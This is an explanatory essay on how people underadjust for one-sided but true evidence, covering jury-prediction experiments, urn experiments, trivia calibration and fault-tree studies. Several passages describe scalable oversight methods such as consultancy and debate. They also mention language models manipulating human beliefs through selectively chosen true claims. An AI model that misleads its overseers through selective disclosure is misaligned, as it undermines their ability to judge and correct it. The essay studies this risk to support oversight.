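# How people judge true but one-sided evidence, and what this means for overseeing AI

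## What a listener should conclude from evidence chosen by one side

One-sided evidence consists of true facts or sound arguments that someone has picked because they favour one conclusion, leaving out the rest. For example, a father in a custody dispute might truthfully tell a friend that he has more money than the mother and can provide better for the child. He does not add that the mother has more time for the child, which is also true and which she would mention if she were there. The friend could check each of the father's statements and find them all true, but she still would not know what he left out. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, use a dispute of this kind to introduce an experiment in which students predicted jury votes after reading one side's arguments.

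Psychologists have studied since at least the 1990s whether people who hear only one side of a story allow for what they haven't heard. Economists study the same problem among journalists, defence lawyers and advertisers, who may be unable to fabricate evidence but can choose which evidence to present. The problem now matters for AI safety too, because a person who checks a capable AI system's work may see only the facts the system presents. Banning false statements would not solve this problem. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cites work in which language models, the systems behind chatbots, manipulated beliefs without relying on directly false claims.

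### What the listener knows about the gap

The friend in the custody case knows that the mother has a side, but some listeners don't know that their source has one. Someone who reads what looks like a complete summary, and has no reason to suspect an omission, will take it at face value. In its economic model, *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) calls the result a "naive belief", meaning one that depends only on the findings the sender disclosed and not on the sender's strategy for disclosing them. This reader may have reasoned well but lacked a fact that a warning could supply.

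The friend is in a harder position because she knows that something is missing, but not what, how much, or how the father chose what to present. Brenner and colleagues remark that a listener like her should obviously compensate for the missing side, but that it is less obvious how. They describe two methods, which she could also combine. She can try to construct the mother's arguments herself, or she can skip the details and judge which parent seems to have the stronger case. Either way she is guessing, partly because she cannot tell how much material the father had to choose from. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), a theoretical paper, concludes that reported data are less informative when receivers cannot verify whether the sender omitted data or how much data the sender saw. Evidence that sharply separates the possibilities makes up for part of the loss.

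A listener can judge one-sided evidence much better if they know the source's selection rule, which is how it decides what to show and what to leave out. If they also know how much material the source applied the rule to, they can work out how to adjust their judgment for the evidence they did not see.

### Four true facts from a small pool and from a large one

The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more probable the observation is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim before the observation by this ratio gives the odds afterwards, so a ratio of 1 leaves belief unchanged.

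Suppose a pool of evidence bears on a claim. Each item independently favours the claim with probability 2/3 if the claim is true and 1/3 if it is false. An advocate for the claim searches the pool and shows the listener four favourable items whenever it can find that many. The listener starts out 50% confident in the claim and then sees four favourable items, all genuine.

If the pool holds only four items, the advocate had no choice about which to show. All four are favourable with probability (2/3)⁴ = 16/81 if the claim is true and (1/3)⁴ = 1/81 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 16, so a listener who started at even odds should move to 16 to 1, or about 94% confidence that the claim is true.

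If the pool holds twenty items, the advocate needs only four good ones out of the twenty, and the ratio is

P(at least 4 favourable | true) / P(at least 4 favourable | false) ≈ 1.00 / 0.94 ≈ 1.06.

The listener's belief in the claim should rise from 50% to about 52%. An advocate with this much material could produce four favourable items 94% of the time if the claim were false, so the four items are almost no evidence for it, even though all of them are true. The same calculation for other pool sizes gives the following.

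| Items in the pool | Chance of showing four if the claim is true | Chance of showing four if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 1% | 16 | 94% |
| 6 | 68% | 10% | 6.8 | 87% |
| 10 | 98% | 44% | 2.2 | 69% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 94% | 1.06 | 52% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 50% |

The listener needs to know the speaker's rule for choosing what to report, as well as the size of the pool. Yudkowsky (2007) gives an example in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* A coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, and both kinds of coin are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, and it does vary widely with the speaker's rule. If the speaker had decided in advance to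 report those three flips, whatever they showed, the likelihood ratio is 8 and the probability is 89%. If the speaker reports three heads whenever there are at least three, the ratio is about 1.4 and the probability is 59%. If the speaker always lists every head, the other seven flips were tails, so the ratio is 1/16 and the probability is 6%.

So a listener should condition on the fact that this speaker, following this rule, reported those flips, and not just on the flips themselves. People make the same mistake in the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another and reveals an empty room, and the contestant may switch. Switching helps if the host always opens a door to an empty room, makes no difference if the host always opens that particular door no matter what, and loses if the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the winning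 one.

### Why a better searcher calls for a larger adjustment

The table's false-claim column gives the chance that the advocate could have made exactly this case for a false claim. That chance rises from about 1% to nearly 100% as the pool grows. A more capable searcher has, in effect, a larger pool, because it gets through more documents, thinks of more arguments and recognises useful items that a weaker searcher would miss. The same four facts therefore deserve less weight when they come from the better searcher. A listener who starts from the face-value answer of 94% needs to lower it by 7 points if the advocate had six items to work with, and by 42 points if it had twenty.

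*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) derives this in a more general model. A sender sees N pieces of evidence and can show a receiver at most K of them. The receiver should be more sceptical of any given message when N is larger. If K stays fixed while N grows without limit, the correlation between the truth and the receiver's response falls to zero.

That result depends on K staying fixed, and a listener may be able to ask for more. If the listener insists on twelve favourable items from the pool of twenty, an advocate for a true claim can supply them 81% of the time and an advocate for a false one only 1.3% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 62. That is far below the 4,096 that twelve items would give if taken at face value, but it still raises a 50% belief to 98%. In the model of Farina and colleagues, too, raising K with N fixed always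 makes communication more informative. A commenter signing as "g" under Yudkowsky's essay argued that if the listener expects plenty of evidence on each side regardless, the arguer must produce a good deal of it before the listener's estimate should change much.

Weak evidence from a capable searcher can also count against the claim. If an advocate with twenty items shows only three favourable ones because it has no fourth, the listener can infer that the other seventeen are unfavourable. The odds are then 16,384 to 1 against the claim, although everything the advocate showed was true and favoured it. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, draws a similar conclusion from a statistical model of arguments: someone who sees less than the best data for a position may reasonably move away from it. (Economists rely on a related inference in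 the theory of unravelling, where silence about quality counts as bad news.) A larger pool of evidence therefore does not always leave the listener worse informed overall. When the sender can show three pieces of evidence, the theory in Farina and colleagues predicts a correlation between truth and response of 0.69 if the sender has just those three, 0.84 if it has ten and 0.22 if it has fifty. As the pool grows from three to ten, weak messages become rarer but more reliably indicate a false claim.

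All of this assumes that the listener knows the size of the pool, which the friend in the custody case does not. Suppose she considers a pool of four and a pool of twenty equally likely. Her answer should then be about 56%, not the 73% she would get by averaging 94% for the small pool and 52% for the large one. An advocate with only four items seldom finds that all four are favourable, whereas an advocate with twenty almost always finds four, so seeing four favourable items should raise her estimate of the chance that the pool was large from 50% to about 90%. A listener who is unsure how much the other party had to choose from should therefore not simply average the two answers.

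### Adjusting too little

The four facts should move the listener somewhat. The likelihood ratio is at least 1 in every row of the table, and a listener who goes from 50% to 52% after hearing from the advocate with twenty items has updated correctly. The mistake is adjusting too little for the advocate's selection. A listener who starts from the face-value figure of 94%, remembers that the advocate chose the evidence, and settles on 75% has moved in the right direction but is still 23 points too high. In the extreme form, called selection neglect, the listener treats the evidence shown as if it were all the evidence or a fair sample of it.

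Listeners can also discount one-sided evidence too much. Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse for ignoring whatever one dislikes. Someone who has already taken a side probably knows that side's best arguments, so an opponent's selective case gives them no reason to assume there is more evidence for their own side that they haven't seen. The opponent's facts still count. Yudkowsky's advice to beware of filtered arguments is for people who hear an argument for the first time and from one side only.

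Measuring the failure requires knowing how large the adjustment should have been. Farina and colleagues designed an experiment that made this known, with 414 undergraduates at Columbia and New York University. Each sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow and saw some balls drawn from it. The letter A appeared on 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% of those in the yellow urn. The sender then showed some of the drawn balls to a receiver, who guessed the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more the higher the guess, and receivers earned more, on average, the closer it was to the truth. Receivers knew how many balls the sender had drawn and how many the sender could show, and after each of the thirty rounds they learned which balls the sender had drawn.

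Receivers who saw a single A guessed 0.82 on average when the sender had drawn one ball, almost exactly what one randomly drawn A is worth, and 0.64 when the sender had drawn fifty. Fifty draws from a yellow urn include at least one A 99.5% of the time, so if senders always showed their best ball, the second guess should have been about 0.50. But some senders were reluctant to mislead and held back their good balls when the urn was yellow, which made an A more trustworthy than it would otherwise have been. The fairer benchmark is therefore the best response to what senders in the experiment did. By that standard, for equally favourable messages, receivers who could see one ball should have lowered their guesses by 26 points on a 100-point scale when the sender had fifty balls rather than one. They lowered them by 17. Receivers who could see three balls should have lowered their guesses by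 43 points when the sender had fifty rather than three, and they lowered them by 28. Both groups made about two thirds of the adjustment they needed, and ignorance of the pool's size can't explain the shortfall because they knew it.

### Bringing in the other side

A listener can also hear from the other side instead of trying to adjust for what one side left out. Yudkowsky says most legal processes work on the theory that, between prosecution and defence, someone has a motive to present any given piece of evidence. He adds that many real problems have more than two sides, and have answers that neither of two opposing parties will readily find.

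Research on AI oversight compares arrangements of both kinds under its own names. The judge is the person or AI model that must decide which answer is right. Scalable oversight covers methods by which a weaker judge is meant to supervise a more capable AI system. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes the goal as letting humans give accurate training signals to superhuman AI. In consultancy, one adviser argues to the judge for an answer that the experimenters assign, usually the wrong one half the time, and in most versions the judge can ask questions. With those even odds, the judge learns nothing from which answer the adviser defends and has to go by the quality of the defence. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend, so the choice can be informative. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*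 (2026) observes that a person outside the laboratory who is deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in an interaction structured like consultancy. In double consultancy, the judge reads separate arguments for both answers, neither of which replies to the other. In debate, two advisers defend opposite answers before the judge and can rebut each other, typically over a fixed number of rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with double consultancy to measure how much the rebuttals matter to the judge's decision.

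## Legal disputes heard from one side

A party to a lawsuit knows its own case better than its opponent's case. Lawyers sometimes hold a mock trial before the real one, in which someone argues the opponent's case. Brenner and colleagues mention that clients are often surprised and dismayed by how strong that case is, even when they already knew its general form. These clients had overestimated their chances. They may have failed to allow for arguments they hadn't heard, but they also wanted to win, so wishful thinking could explain the mistake too. Brenner and colleagues removed this motive by giving legal cases to students who had no stake in either side.

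### The Thornton case and the students' task

In one of the cases, David Thornton, a 43-year-old union representative, visits a Thrifty Drug store to talk to union employees. Within ten minutes a manager tells him that he can no longer talk to them on the shop floor and must see them in a back room during their breaks. The union's contract allows the store to require this, but the store has never enforced the rule. Thornton can comply, leave or face arrest. He replies that he has always been free to talk to employees on the floor for up to ten minutes, as long as he doesn't disrupt business. He says he would rather be arrested than change his routine. The police handcuff him in the store for trespassing and put him briefly in a holding cell. Nothing comes of the charges, and Thornton sues for false arrest.

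Every participant who received this case read that background. Some also read a paragraph of arguments for Thornton: that the manager had changed a three-year-old practice, and that Thrifty never meant to prosecute Thornton and only wanted to scare him out of representing the employees vigorously. Others read a paragraph of arguments for Thrifty: that Article 10 of the contract gave the manager the right to make the demand, that the store had ended the old practice because the interviews took too much time, and that it was irrelevant how recently the practice had changed.

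Someone who had read only Thornton's paragraph could have worked out most of Thrifty's, because the background already mentions that the contract allowed the manager's request. Brenner and colleagues tried to write all their cases so that the arguments added no new facts and were fairly predictable from the background. This case didn't quite meet that aim, since Thrifty's complaint about the time the interviews took appears only in Thrifty's paragraph, but a careful reader could work out each side's main point from the background alone.

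The students predicted how many of twenty other students, the "jurors", had sided with the plaintiff. The jurors had read both sides, and each had voted without discussing the case. The experimenters repeatedly told the students who had read only one side, in writing and aloud, that the jurors had seen both. They also explained that they had assigned the sides by chance, so receiving Thornton's paragraph didn't suggest that it was the better one. These students therefore knew much more about their position than the friend who hears only the father in a custody dispute. They knew what kind of material was missing, who had seen it, and why they hadn't.

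The students could learn something from the quality of an argument for Thornton, but not from its existence, because the experimenters had written one for each side of every case. A student who found the argument better than they expected from the background should have predicted more votes for Thornton, and one who found it worse should have predicted fewer. If students' expectations were about right on average, these changes would roughly cancel out over a set of cases, and readers of the plaintiff's and defendant's sides would predict about the same number of votes.

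### What readers of one side predicted

The first experiment used six cases, simplified from real ones: two civil, two criminal and two about child custody. ("Plaintiff" here also covers the prosecution in the criminal cases and the mother in the custody cases.) The participants were students at San Jose State University. A group of 34 served as the jurors. They read both sides of every case, voted, and then predicted how twenty other jurors like themselves had voted. The other 106 students read only the background for two cases, the plaintiff's side for two and the defendant's side for two. (These group sizes add up to 140, although Brenner and colleagues give the total as 137.)

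Each student also gave a range that they felt 90% sure contained the real number of votes. A narrower range indicates more confidence. The errors in the table are the differences between the predicted and actual shares of the vote. The last column keeps the sign of the errors, so a positive number means the group expected too many votes for the plaintiff.

| What the students read | Predicted votes for the plaintiff, out of 20 | Width of the 90% range, in votes | Average size of error | Average error with direction |
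|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 0.21 | +0.03 |
| Plaintiff's side | 12.3 | 10.5 | 0.22 | +0.13 |
| Defendant's side | 9.5 | 10.3 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| Both sides | 11.3 | 11.1 | 0.18 | +0.09 |

Students who had read the plaintiff's side predicted 2.8 more votes for the plaintiff than students who had read the defendant's side. The difference went the same way in all six cases, ranging from half a vote to 5.9 votes. Both groups' predictions also differed reliably from those of students who had read everything.

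Brenner and colleagues summarise the one-sided readers as generally less accurate, but only those who read the plaintiff's side were. Readers of the defendant's side did as well as readers of both. The last column suggests that this was because two errors cancelled. Students who read both sides overestimated their own group's support for the plaintiff by 9 percentage points, or almost two votes in twenty, and reading only the defendant's side lowered predictions by about the same amount. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of bias in this experiment. The gap between the two one-sided groups is a better test, because both were predicting the same votes and their differing averages could not both be right.

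However, the gap doesn't show how much the students adjusted for the missing side. To measure that, the experimenters would have needed another group to predict the votes of jurors who had read only the plaintiff's side. The adjustment would have been the difference between those predictions and the ones in the table. Without that group, the result is consistent with either a small correction or complete selection neglect.

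One-sided reading had the largest effect in cases where both sides had strong arguments. Brenner and colleagues had other students rate how persuasive each side was. The gap between the one-sided groups was larger when the two ratings were close together (a correlation of −0.75 with the difference between them) and when their average was high (0.46). It was also larger when the jurors' vote was closer to an even split (−0.40 with the size of the majority). This pattern is plausible, because a reader who misses a weak argument has missed little that would have changed anyone's vote. But the evidence for it is thin, because the correlations compare only six cases. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none of these does.

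### Confidence from a consistent story

Students who had read one side gave ranges 10.4 votes wide on average, compared with 11.1 for students who had read both. The one-sided readers' ranges should have been wider, because they didn't know the other side's arguments, in addition to being unsure how jurors would react.

The difference is only 0.7 of a vote, which is small compared with the differences between groups of students. Experiment 2 tested whether voting first had affected the jurors' predictions and found no reliable effect. Its 54 Stanford students read both sides, and their ranges averaged 8.8 votes whether or not they had voted. These ranges were 2.3 votes narrower than those of San Jose students who had read the same material. The 0.7-vote difference is still interesting because students who read only one side gave narrower ranges than those who read both, even though they had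 less information. The same pattern appeared in the third experiment, where the ranges were 7.9 votes for one side and 8.6 for both.

Brenner and colleagues explain it with an idea from earlier work by Kahneman and Tversky, that people feel sure of a prediction when the information behind it fits together. One side's argument fits together because its author has left out whatever conflicts with it. In the first experiment, adding one side's argument to the background narrowed the range slightly, and students who had both arguments gave the widest ranges.

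If confidence depends mainly on whether pieces of information agree, a one-sided account can increase it while making the prediction worse. The same idea can reconcile two older findings that Brenner and colleagues discuss. Oskamp (1965) found that people grew more confident as they received more information, although their accuracy hardly changed. The new information in his study generally agreed with the old. Peterson and Pitz asked people to predict how many games baseball teams would win in a season. When they added information that conflicted with what people already had, such as poor hitting on a team with good pitching, people generally gave wider ranges for their predictions, suggesting they were less confident.

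Practice didn't help the one-sided readers either. Their ranges narrowed over the six cases, while the ranges of the students who read both sides widened. Perhaps seeing conflicting arguments in each new case reminded those students how hard the votes were to predict.

Hearing both sides doesn't always keep people uncertain, though. *It Must Have Been Him* (Carbone, 2015) describes earlier research in which people deciding a case reached highly confident and polarised decisions even though both sides were compelling. These results may differ from those of the Thornton experiments because people in the earlier research had to decide the case themselves, whereas Brenner and colleagues asked students to forecast other people's votes, which they could do while remaining undecided. So although readers of both sides gave wider ranges, someone who has to pick a winner may not be as modest after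 hearing both.

### The same cases on video

To make the legal arguments more realistic than a paragraph on paper, Brenner and colleagues filmed actors presenting the two civil cases, including Thornton's, for the third experiment. An actor stood behind a podium and argued to the camera for nearly four minutes, much as a lawyer would in a closing speech. The 203 students, again from San Jose State, could follow the background on a written transcript but had to listen to the arguments.

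Students who heard only the plaintiff's lawyer predicted 12.6 votes for the plaintiff. Those who heard both lawyers predicted 9.9, and those who heard only the defendant's lawyer predicted 7.7. The two one-sided groups were 4.9 votes apart, compared with 2.8 in the first experiment. Their predictions were slightly less accurate than those of students who heard both lawyers (an average error of 0.24 versus 0.22), but the difference was too small to be reliable.

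The bias appeared in every comparison, but its size varied a good deal from one group of students to another, and nothing in these results links that variation to the argument's length or to whether it was written or spoken. The 2.8 votes are an average over six cases, and in the two civil cases alone, the written arguments had already produced a gap of 3.6. In the fourth experiment, written arguments for the same two cases produced a gap of 7.1 votes among Stanford students, larger than the gap with video.

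### Asking how strong the other side is

In the fourth experiment, Brenner and colleagues tested a remedy. They gave Stanford students the written arguments for one side of each civil case, the plaintiff's in one and the defendant's in the other. (They report 149 participants, but the degrees of freedom in their statistical tests imply about 85.) Half the students predicted the votes as before. The other half first read a reminder that the jurors had seen both sides. Before predicting, they rated how strong they expected the other side's arguments to be compared with the ones they had read, on a five-point scale from "much weaker" to "much stronger".

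The question reduced the gap between the one-sided groups from 7.1 votes to 2.7, although the students were given no new information about the missing arguments. The gap fell in both cases, from 9.8 votes to 3.8 in one and from 4.9 to 1.8 in the other. (These figures average slightly more than the overall ones Brenner and colleagues give in their text.)

The students' answers to the question also help to explain the bias. They might have thought about the missing side and assumed it was weak. Brenner and colleagues point to studies in which people seem to fill in an object's missing feature with a below-average value. Or the students might not have thought much about the missing side. They rated the unseen side 2.8 on average, on a five-point scale where 3 meant equal strength. Unbiased ratings would have averaged close to 3 whichever side was stronger, because some students were rating the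 plaintiff's side and others the defendant's. If Thrifty had the better case, unbiased students who had read Thornton's paragraph would tick "stronger" and those who had read Thrifty's would tick "weaker".

Students who were asked to rate the strength of the unseen side underrated it only slightly. Those who weren't asked made predictions as if it were very weak. In one case, readers of the plaintiff's side expected 15.7 of the twenty jurors to vote for the plaintiff, while readers of the defendant's side expected 5.9. Brenner and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from failing to consider the other side carefully. The ratings support this conclusion, since the students could judge the other side's strength sensibly but mostly didn't use that judgment until someone asked for it.

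After making their predictions, the students who had rated the other side also said how confident they would have been if they had seen both sides' arguments. Sixty percent expected to be more confident, 15% equally confident and 25% less confident. Most of them therefore accepted that a person with half the arguments should be less sure, yet in the earlier experiments students with half the arguments had been more sure than those who saw both sides.

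No one has shown that the remedy makes predictions more accurate. The fourth experiment had no group that read both sides, and Brenner and colleagues report neither errors nor ranges for it. The one-sided groups' predictions became less inconsistent with each other, but they could have converged on a wrong number. The question might also lead cautious students to predict something closer to an even split of ten votes each. Caution can't be the whole explanation, because in one case the question moved the predictions of students who read the plaintiff's side from 10.5 votes to 8.6, which is further from an even split.

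### Listing reasons against one's own answer

Brenner and colleagues describe two ways to deal with a missing side. People can rate the other side or, with more effort, construct its arguments one by one. They suggest that instructions to construct the arguments might reduce the bias further, but they didn't test this. The nearest evidence comes from *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), which studied people judging their own knowledge. In that task, the same person gathers the evidence for an answer and then decides how far to trust it.

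The volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave the probability that they were right. They answered ten questions this way. Before answering another ten, they filled in a table with every reason they could think of for and against each answer, and rated the strength of each.

In the ordinary condition, the volunteers were 72.0% confident on average and right 62.9% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9.1 percentage points. After listing reasons, they were 69.7% confident and right 66.9% of the time, which reduced their overconfidence to 2.8 points. Much of this improvement came from greater accuracy, although the increase in accuracy was not statistically reliable by itself.

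A second experiment tested which reasons mattered. This time the volunteers chose an answer first and then wrote either the best reason for it, the best reason against it, or one of each. Writing a supporting reason barely changed overconfidence, which went from 9.8 points to 9.4. Koriat and colleagues infer that people already think of supporting reasons without being told to. The result also suggests that extra effort alone doesn't help. Writing a contradicting reason reduced overconfidence from 7.4 points to 5.2, and it reliably improved a calibration score that measures how far stated probabilities are from the actual rate of correct answers.

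People found this hard. Eleven of the 66 volunteers asked to contradict themselves wrote only or mostly supporting reasons instead. Koriat and colleagues left these eleven out of the main analysis, but the improvement was still significant when they were included.

Surprisingly, writing one supporting and one contradicting reason did not reliably improve calibration. Koriat and colleagues found that the contradicting reasons in this group often just qualified the supporting ones, and they suspect that thinking of even one supporting reason may be enough to establish the bias. But the calibration score, on which lower is better, fell by 0.006 both among people who wrote only a contradicting reason (from 0.015 to 0.009) and among people who wrote both (from 0.012 to 0.006), though only the first drop was statistically significant. Better support for their explanation comes from another group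 of 44 people, who wrote a reason for each answer before choosing between them and whose calibration did not improve at all.

These experiments don't show whether listing reasons works better than rating the other side, because one remedy reduced a gap in predicted votes and the other reduced overconfidence about trivia, so the sizes of the effects can't be compared. Listing contrary reasons requires people to think of some, and many of the volunteers struggled to find even one, whereas someone with no idea what the other side would say can still tick a box. Both remedies require a response about the opposing case. In the first experiment, Brenner and colleagues had only reminded one-sided readers, at every case, that the jurors had seen more, and the bias still appeared. Koriat and colleagues describe a similar result for hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as having been predictable.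 Warning people about the bias didn't reduce it, but having them explain how a different outcome could have happened reduced it greatly.

Even a person who has listed the contrary reasons may not use them well. In the first of the trivia experiments, confidence correlated with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer (0.66), but not with the strength of the first reason against it (−0.02) or for the rejected answer (0.00), although the volunteers had just written down and rated these reasons. Koriat and colleagues think that the exercise lowers confidence in general, but that people still rely on supporting evidence to decide which answers to be most confident about.

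More caution in general would be a seriously limited remedy for someone hearing an advocate. When an advocate picks four favourable items from a pool, the right adjustment can be anything from zero to more than 40 percentage points, depending on the pool's size. A listener who becomes a little more cautious about everything will discount some honest cases too much and still believe some empty ones.

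### Other explanations for the bias

People usually assume that what someone gives them to read is relevant to the question that follows. A student who received only Thornton's paragraph might have thought the experimenter wanted a prediction based on it. The instructions discouraged this by repeating that the jurors had read more. But they also said that the researchers were interested in judgments based on partial information, which a cooperative student could have taken as a request to rely on the part provided. The fourth experiment doesn't settle whether this happened, because asking about the other side's strength makes students think about that side and also suggests that the experimenter considers it important. Either effect would reduce the gap.

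Paying students for accurate predictions would have helped to separate these explanations, since students trying to earn money have less reason to guess what the experimenter wants. Brenner and colleagues instead gave course credit for taking part, so the students may also have made little effort and relied on the one argument they read. This could well explain some of the gap. But Farina and colleagues paid for accuracy in their experiment with balls drawn from urns, and their receivers still fell about a third short of the adjustment they needed. Incentives might reduce the bias in the legal cases, but they are unlikely to remove it.

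The design of the cases has more bearing on where the result applies. The background contained nearly all the facts, so the students were neglecting arguments they could have worked out themselves. This makes the finding stronger in one way, since it's hard to imagine a missing side that would be easier to allow for. It also makes the remedy look better than it might elsewhere. A student who asks how strong Thrifty's case is can find the contract in the background. The friend in the custody dispute can ask the same question, but she won't find the answer in what she has heard if the father hasn't mentioned how much time the mother has for the child.

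In the custody dispute, a real opponent could tell the friend what the father leaves out. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, argue from a theoretical model that even a naive and biased jury will reach the decision it would have made with full information, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence. Jurors in that model don't have to imagine the missing side or correct for it. The friend hears only from the father, so this result doesn't apply to her.

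## Readers and mechanics who were not told that anything was missing

The students who predicted jury votes knew that they had read only one side, because the experimenters repeatedly told them. People outside the laboratory often get no such notice. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) give the example of a driver waiting behind another car at a stop sign. The road looks clear, but the car in front doesn't move. The driver thinks about honking, without suspecting that any information is missing. Then a mother pushing a stroller comes into view.

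### Half an article about two schools

Gehlbach and colleagues recruited people in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform, and kept the 1,261 who passed an attention check. Everyone read an article about a fictional school whose local water source was drying up. The school could stay separate and hope for rain, or take the risks of merging with another school. One version of the article, read by 252 people, gave three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. Another 503 people read only the neutral fact and the arguments for merging, and 506 read only the neutral fact and the arguments for staying separate. People who read a one-sided version had no way of knowing that a fuller one existed.

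Of the readers who saw everything, 55% recommended merging, compared with about 88% of those who saw only the arguments for merging and about 23% of those who saw only the arguments for staying separate.

The one-sided readers were also more confident. They rated how sure they were that their choice was the smartest one for the school board on a scale from 0 to 100, and averaged 71, compared with 65 for people who had read both sides. The difference is modest, at 0.3 standard deviations, but it comes from almost 1,200 people. The slightly narrower ranges in the jury-prediction study also suggested that people can be more confident with half the arguments than with all of them, but this result is firmer evidence.

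To find out whether the one-sided readers sensed that something was missing, Gehlbach and colleagues asked half of them to rate the information they had, before showing them anything more. Their ratings matched those of the people who had read everything, with a difference of 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval −0.021 to 0.022). Both groups also rated their own competence to make the decision equally high, at about 0.8.

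The ratings of the information are weaker evidence than they look, because the scale combined five qualities: sufficient quantity, relevance, believability, importance and trustworthiness. An argument for merging can be relevant and believable even if someone has cut the arguments against it, so only the item about quantity bears directly on completeness. People separately rated whether they understood enough of the key details to make a good decision, and every group averaged around two thirds of the way up the scale. Their curiosity to read a second article averaged 70 out of 100 across the groups. They apparently thought they had more to learn but already knew enough to decide.

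The readers also estimated how many other people would make the same choice. Those who had seen the arguments for merging expected 68% to agree with them, and those who had seen the arguments for staying separate expected 65%. It is hard to tell how accurate these estimates were, because the question didn't specify whether the other people would have read one side or both. People can overestimate agreement even after reading both sides. Readers of the full article expected 62% to agree with them, although their own group had split 55 to 45.

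The remaining one-sided readers then read a second article, which contained the arguments they had missed, and gave a new recommendation. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that first opinions would be hard to reverse, and 64% of those who had started with the arguments for merging and 68% of those who had started with the arguments for staying separate did keep theirs. Yet these readers now recommended merging about as often as the people who had read everything at once (55%). Each group had started only about 33 points away from that figure, so a third of each group switching was enough to close the gap, if nearly all of them moved towards the side they had just read. Average confidence also fell, from 71 to 67.

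So the missing half still had an effect when people read it after committing to a recommendation. This may depend on the subject. Gehlbach and colleagues contrast their result with a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper on capital punishment, in which people who already held strong opinions moved further apart after reading mixed evidence. Few people would have a strong opinion about merging two fictional schools. Gehlbach and colleagues had found similar results in an earlier experiment, but it used the same kind of decision, and they call for tests on issues that people already know and care about.

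The school experiment has two opposed sides, as a lawsuit does, but it can't show how much readers should have adjusted for the missing side. Someone who read three arguments for merging couldn't tell how many arguments there were for staying separate, or how good they were. To measure how far people's adjustments fall short, an experiment needs participants who could have estimated what was missing.

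### A car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this using a problem many people know something about, a car that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and divides its possible causes into branches. Engineers use fault trees to estimate how often a complex system will fail, and a forgotten branch can make the system look safer than it is.

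The same researchers describe the study in a later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each cause in a diagram. The full diagram had six named branches and a seventh labelled "all other problems", but some students saw a version without three of the named branches. If those students had allowed properly for the missing causes, they would have assigned as many failures to "all other problems" as the full-diagram group assigned to that category and the three removed branches together.

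The people with pruned diagrams did read in their instructions that the major categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". But everyone else, including the people with the full diagram, read the same sentence, so it gave no clue that the researchers had removed causes as important as the battery or the ignition.

Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The table gives the average percentage of starting failures that each group assigned to each cause. A dash means the group's diagram omitted that cause.

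| Cause | Students, full diagram | Students, first pruned diagram | Students, second pruned diagram | Mechanics, full diagram | Mechanics, first pruned diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 | 10.8 | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 | 24.8 | – |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – | 5.1 | 7.3 |
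| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 | 2.5 | – |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| What "all other problems" should have been | | 46.8 | 61.1 | | 44.1 |
| Number of people | 93 | 29 | 26 | 13 | 16 |

Students with the first pruned diagram should have raised "all other problems" by 39 points but raised it by only 6, about a sixth of the adjustment they needed. Students with the second made 28% of the adjustment they needed. Most of the missing causes' share went to the causes still shown. The battery's share rose from 26% to 43% when the diagram left out the starting and ignition systems. A follow-up study reproduced these findings, and people with pruned diagrams also judged starting failures of any kind to be less likely.

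Expertise seems to reduce people's insensitivity to omissions without eliminating it. On the same pruned diagram, the mechanics made 41% of the adjustment they needed, compared with the students' 16%. That is a larger difference than Slovic and colleagues suggest when they describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as ordinary people. These groups are small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later paper on the same bias, reports a similar pattern. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, though they still adjusted too little.

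The "correct" figures in the table come from other people's answers when they saw the full diagram, not from garage records, so we can use them to check whether the two sets of answers agree, but not whether either is true. The full diagram may also have inflated them. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people blamed a given set of problems for about 30% more failures when the diagram divided it into two branches than when it showed a single one. Going from four categories to one means merging pairs of branches twice. If each merger reverses that 30% increase, grouping alone would reduce the students' benchmark on the first pruned diagram from 47% to about 28%, and the mechanics' from 44% to about 26%. The students' answer of 14% is still only half their adjusted benchmark, while the mechanics' 21.5% is fairly close to theirs. This is a rough calculation, but it suggests that the evidence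 against the students is much stronger than the evidence against the mechanics.

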